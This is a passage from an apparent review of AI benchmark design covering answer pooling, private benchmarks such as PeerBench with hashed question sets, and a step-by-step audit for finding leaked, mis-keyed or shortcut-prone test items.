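*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) keeps the options but makes them harder to eliminate. Its method, answer pooling, combines the options from several questions about one passage into a single list, and the model must match each question to its answer. With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing all five falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1.9 million. On QuALITY, a reading benchmark, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 95.5% to 92.3% and that of the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated groups, the text models did at least as well on QuALITY as in the ordinary format, so the longer list does not explain the drop.

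Answer pooling does not make a model read the passage. On RACE, a set of English exams, models lost 43% of their ordinary accuracy and 37% of their pooled accuracy when the passages were removed. Pooling may even help a model answer without the passage, because the model sees all the questions together. Students who answered SAT questions without the passages said they used the other questions to help them answer.

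### Keeping questions secret

Keeping questions secret protects those that have not yet leaked. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answer keys and scoring rules) private and publishing its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so), as the College Board does with the SAT.

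A secret benchmark is harder to protect than a secret exam because a tester who uses a developer's online service has to send it every question, and the developer may store them. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing questions regularly. Wohnig and colleagues describe a system for this called PeerBench. The organisers would test models in a sealed environment and retire a fixed share of the questions after each round, which they could then publish. If they retired the oldest fifth each time, no question would stay in use for more than five rounds.

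PeerBench would also make some cheating by the organisers detectable. Before a test, they would publish a hash of the questions and answers, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. They would later reveal a random sample, and outsiders could check it against the code. This would show that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the results, but not that the questions were good or that nobody had given them to a favoured developer beforehand. PeerBench is a prototype supported by arguments, not test results. Replacing questions also means that old and new versions have to be put on one scale, which exam boards do with anchor items, questions that appear in both versions.

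The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't look for mistakes. Independent researchers found many of the faults described here, including TruthfulQA's odd-one-out options, because they could read the questions. The owner of a private benchmark may also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI, for example, runs private leaderboards and sells training data to developers. One compromise would be to publish the response matrix without the questions. Outsiders could then calculate the statistics from *Fantastic Bugs* and ask an independent reviewer to read the items whose statistics look wrong.

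For most benchmarks, it is probably best to publish a set of examples, keep a private set for scoring, and release questions once they are retired. Full secrecy makes more sense when the questions themselves are hazardous.

### An audit for a small team

A team with a few hundred questions can combine these methods in the following order.

| Step | What it needs | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
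| 1. Write down what each item measures, what evidence it needs and whether background knowledge counts | The item writers | Any fault; it sets the standard for the later steps |
| 2. Set aside a random fifth of the items as a secret reserve | Enough items to spare | Faults that both sets share |
| 3. Check keys and grading | Results from 60–80 models, or the full answers of a few strong ones | Leaks, and mistakes that all the models share |
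| 4. Withhold the evidence, then the question as well | Three or more models, with several runs each and the options reordered | Patterns that the models have not learned, and which shortcut they used |
| 5. Train a small text-only model on four fifths of the items and test it on the rest | The items, their keys and one GPU | Leaks, prior knowledge, and patterns that involve the withheld evidence |
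| 6. Search the web for the items, and test models that are older than the benchmark | A search tool and older models of similar ability | Copies in private training data |
| 7. Change the evidence so that a different option is correct | New versions of the flagged items and of some others | Shortcuts that the models could use but don't |
| 8. Have two experts review flagged and unflagged items, without saying which are which | Experts in the subject | Leaks, and cues too subtle for people to notice |
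| 9. Repair the items, repeat steps 3 to 5 and compare any deletions with random removal | Models that played no part in the flagging | Shortcuts that none of the steps looks for |

Checking the answer keys comes before the partial-input tests because an item with a wrong key can pass those tests. Models fail the item when the evidence is missing, so it appears to need that evidence. In step 4, four runs per model are enough to remove most of the effect of lucky guesses. A model guessing at random would get only about one of 300 four-option items right in all four runs.

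Step 5 takes little compute. Brown and colleagues needed 36 minutes on one high-end GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench. With only 300 items, a model has much less to learn from, so a low score would be weak reassurance. In step 6, a match is more informative than the lack of one. When BenchMarker's web search reported that an item was online, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed many items that people could find.

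Mixing flagged and unflagged items in step 8 shows whether the flags are useful. If the experts find faults in 30 of 40 flagged items and 28 of 40 unflagged ones, faults are common throughout the benchmark and the flags add almost no information. If they find faults in only 5 of the 40 unflagged items, the team can concentrate on the flagged ones.

The team should test only open models on the reserve, and run them on its own computers, so that no developer receives the questions. After publication, it can compare an open model's accuracy on the public items with its accuracy on the reserve. Because the split was random, the two sets should be about equally hard and avoid the mismatch in subject that can distort other tests for leaks. With 240 public items and 60 in reserve, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of up to seven points. The team would probably notice a leak that added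 20 points to a model's public score, but could easily miss one that added five.
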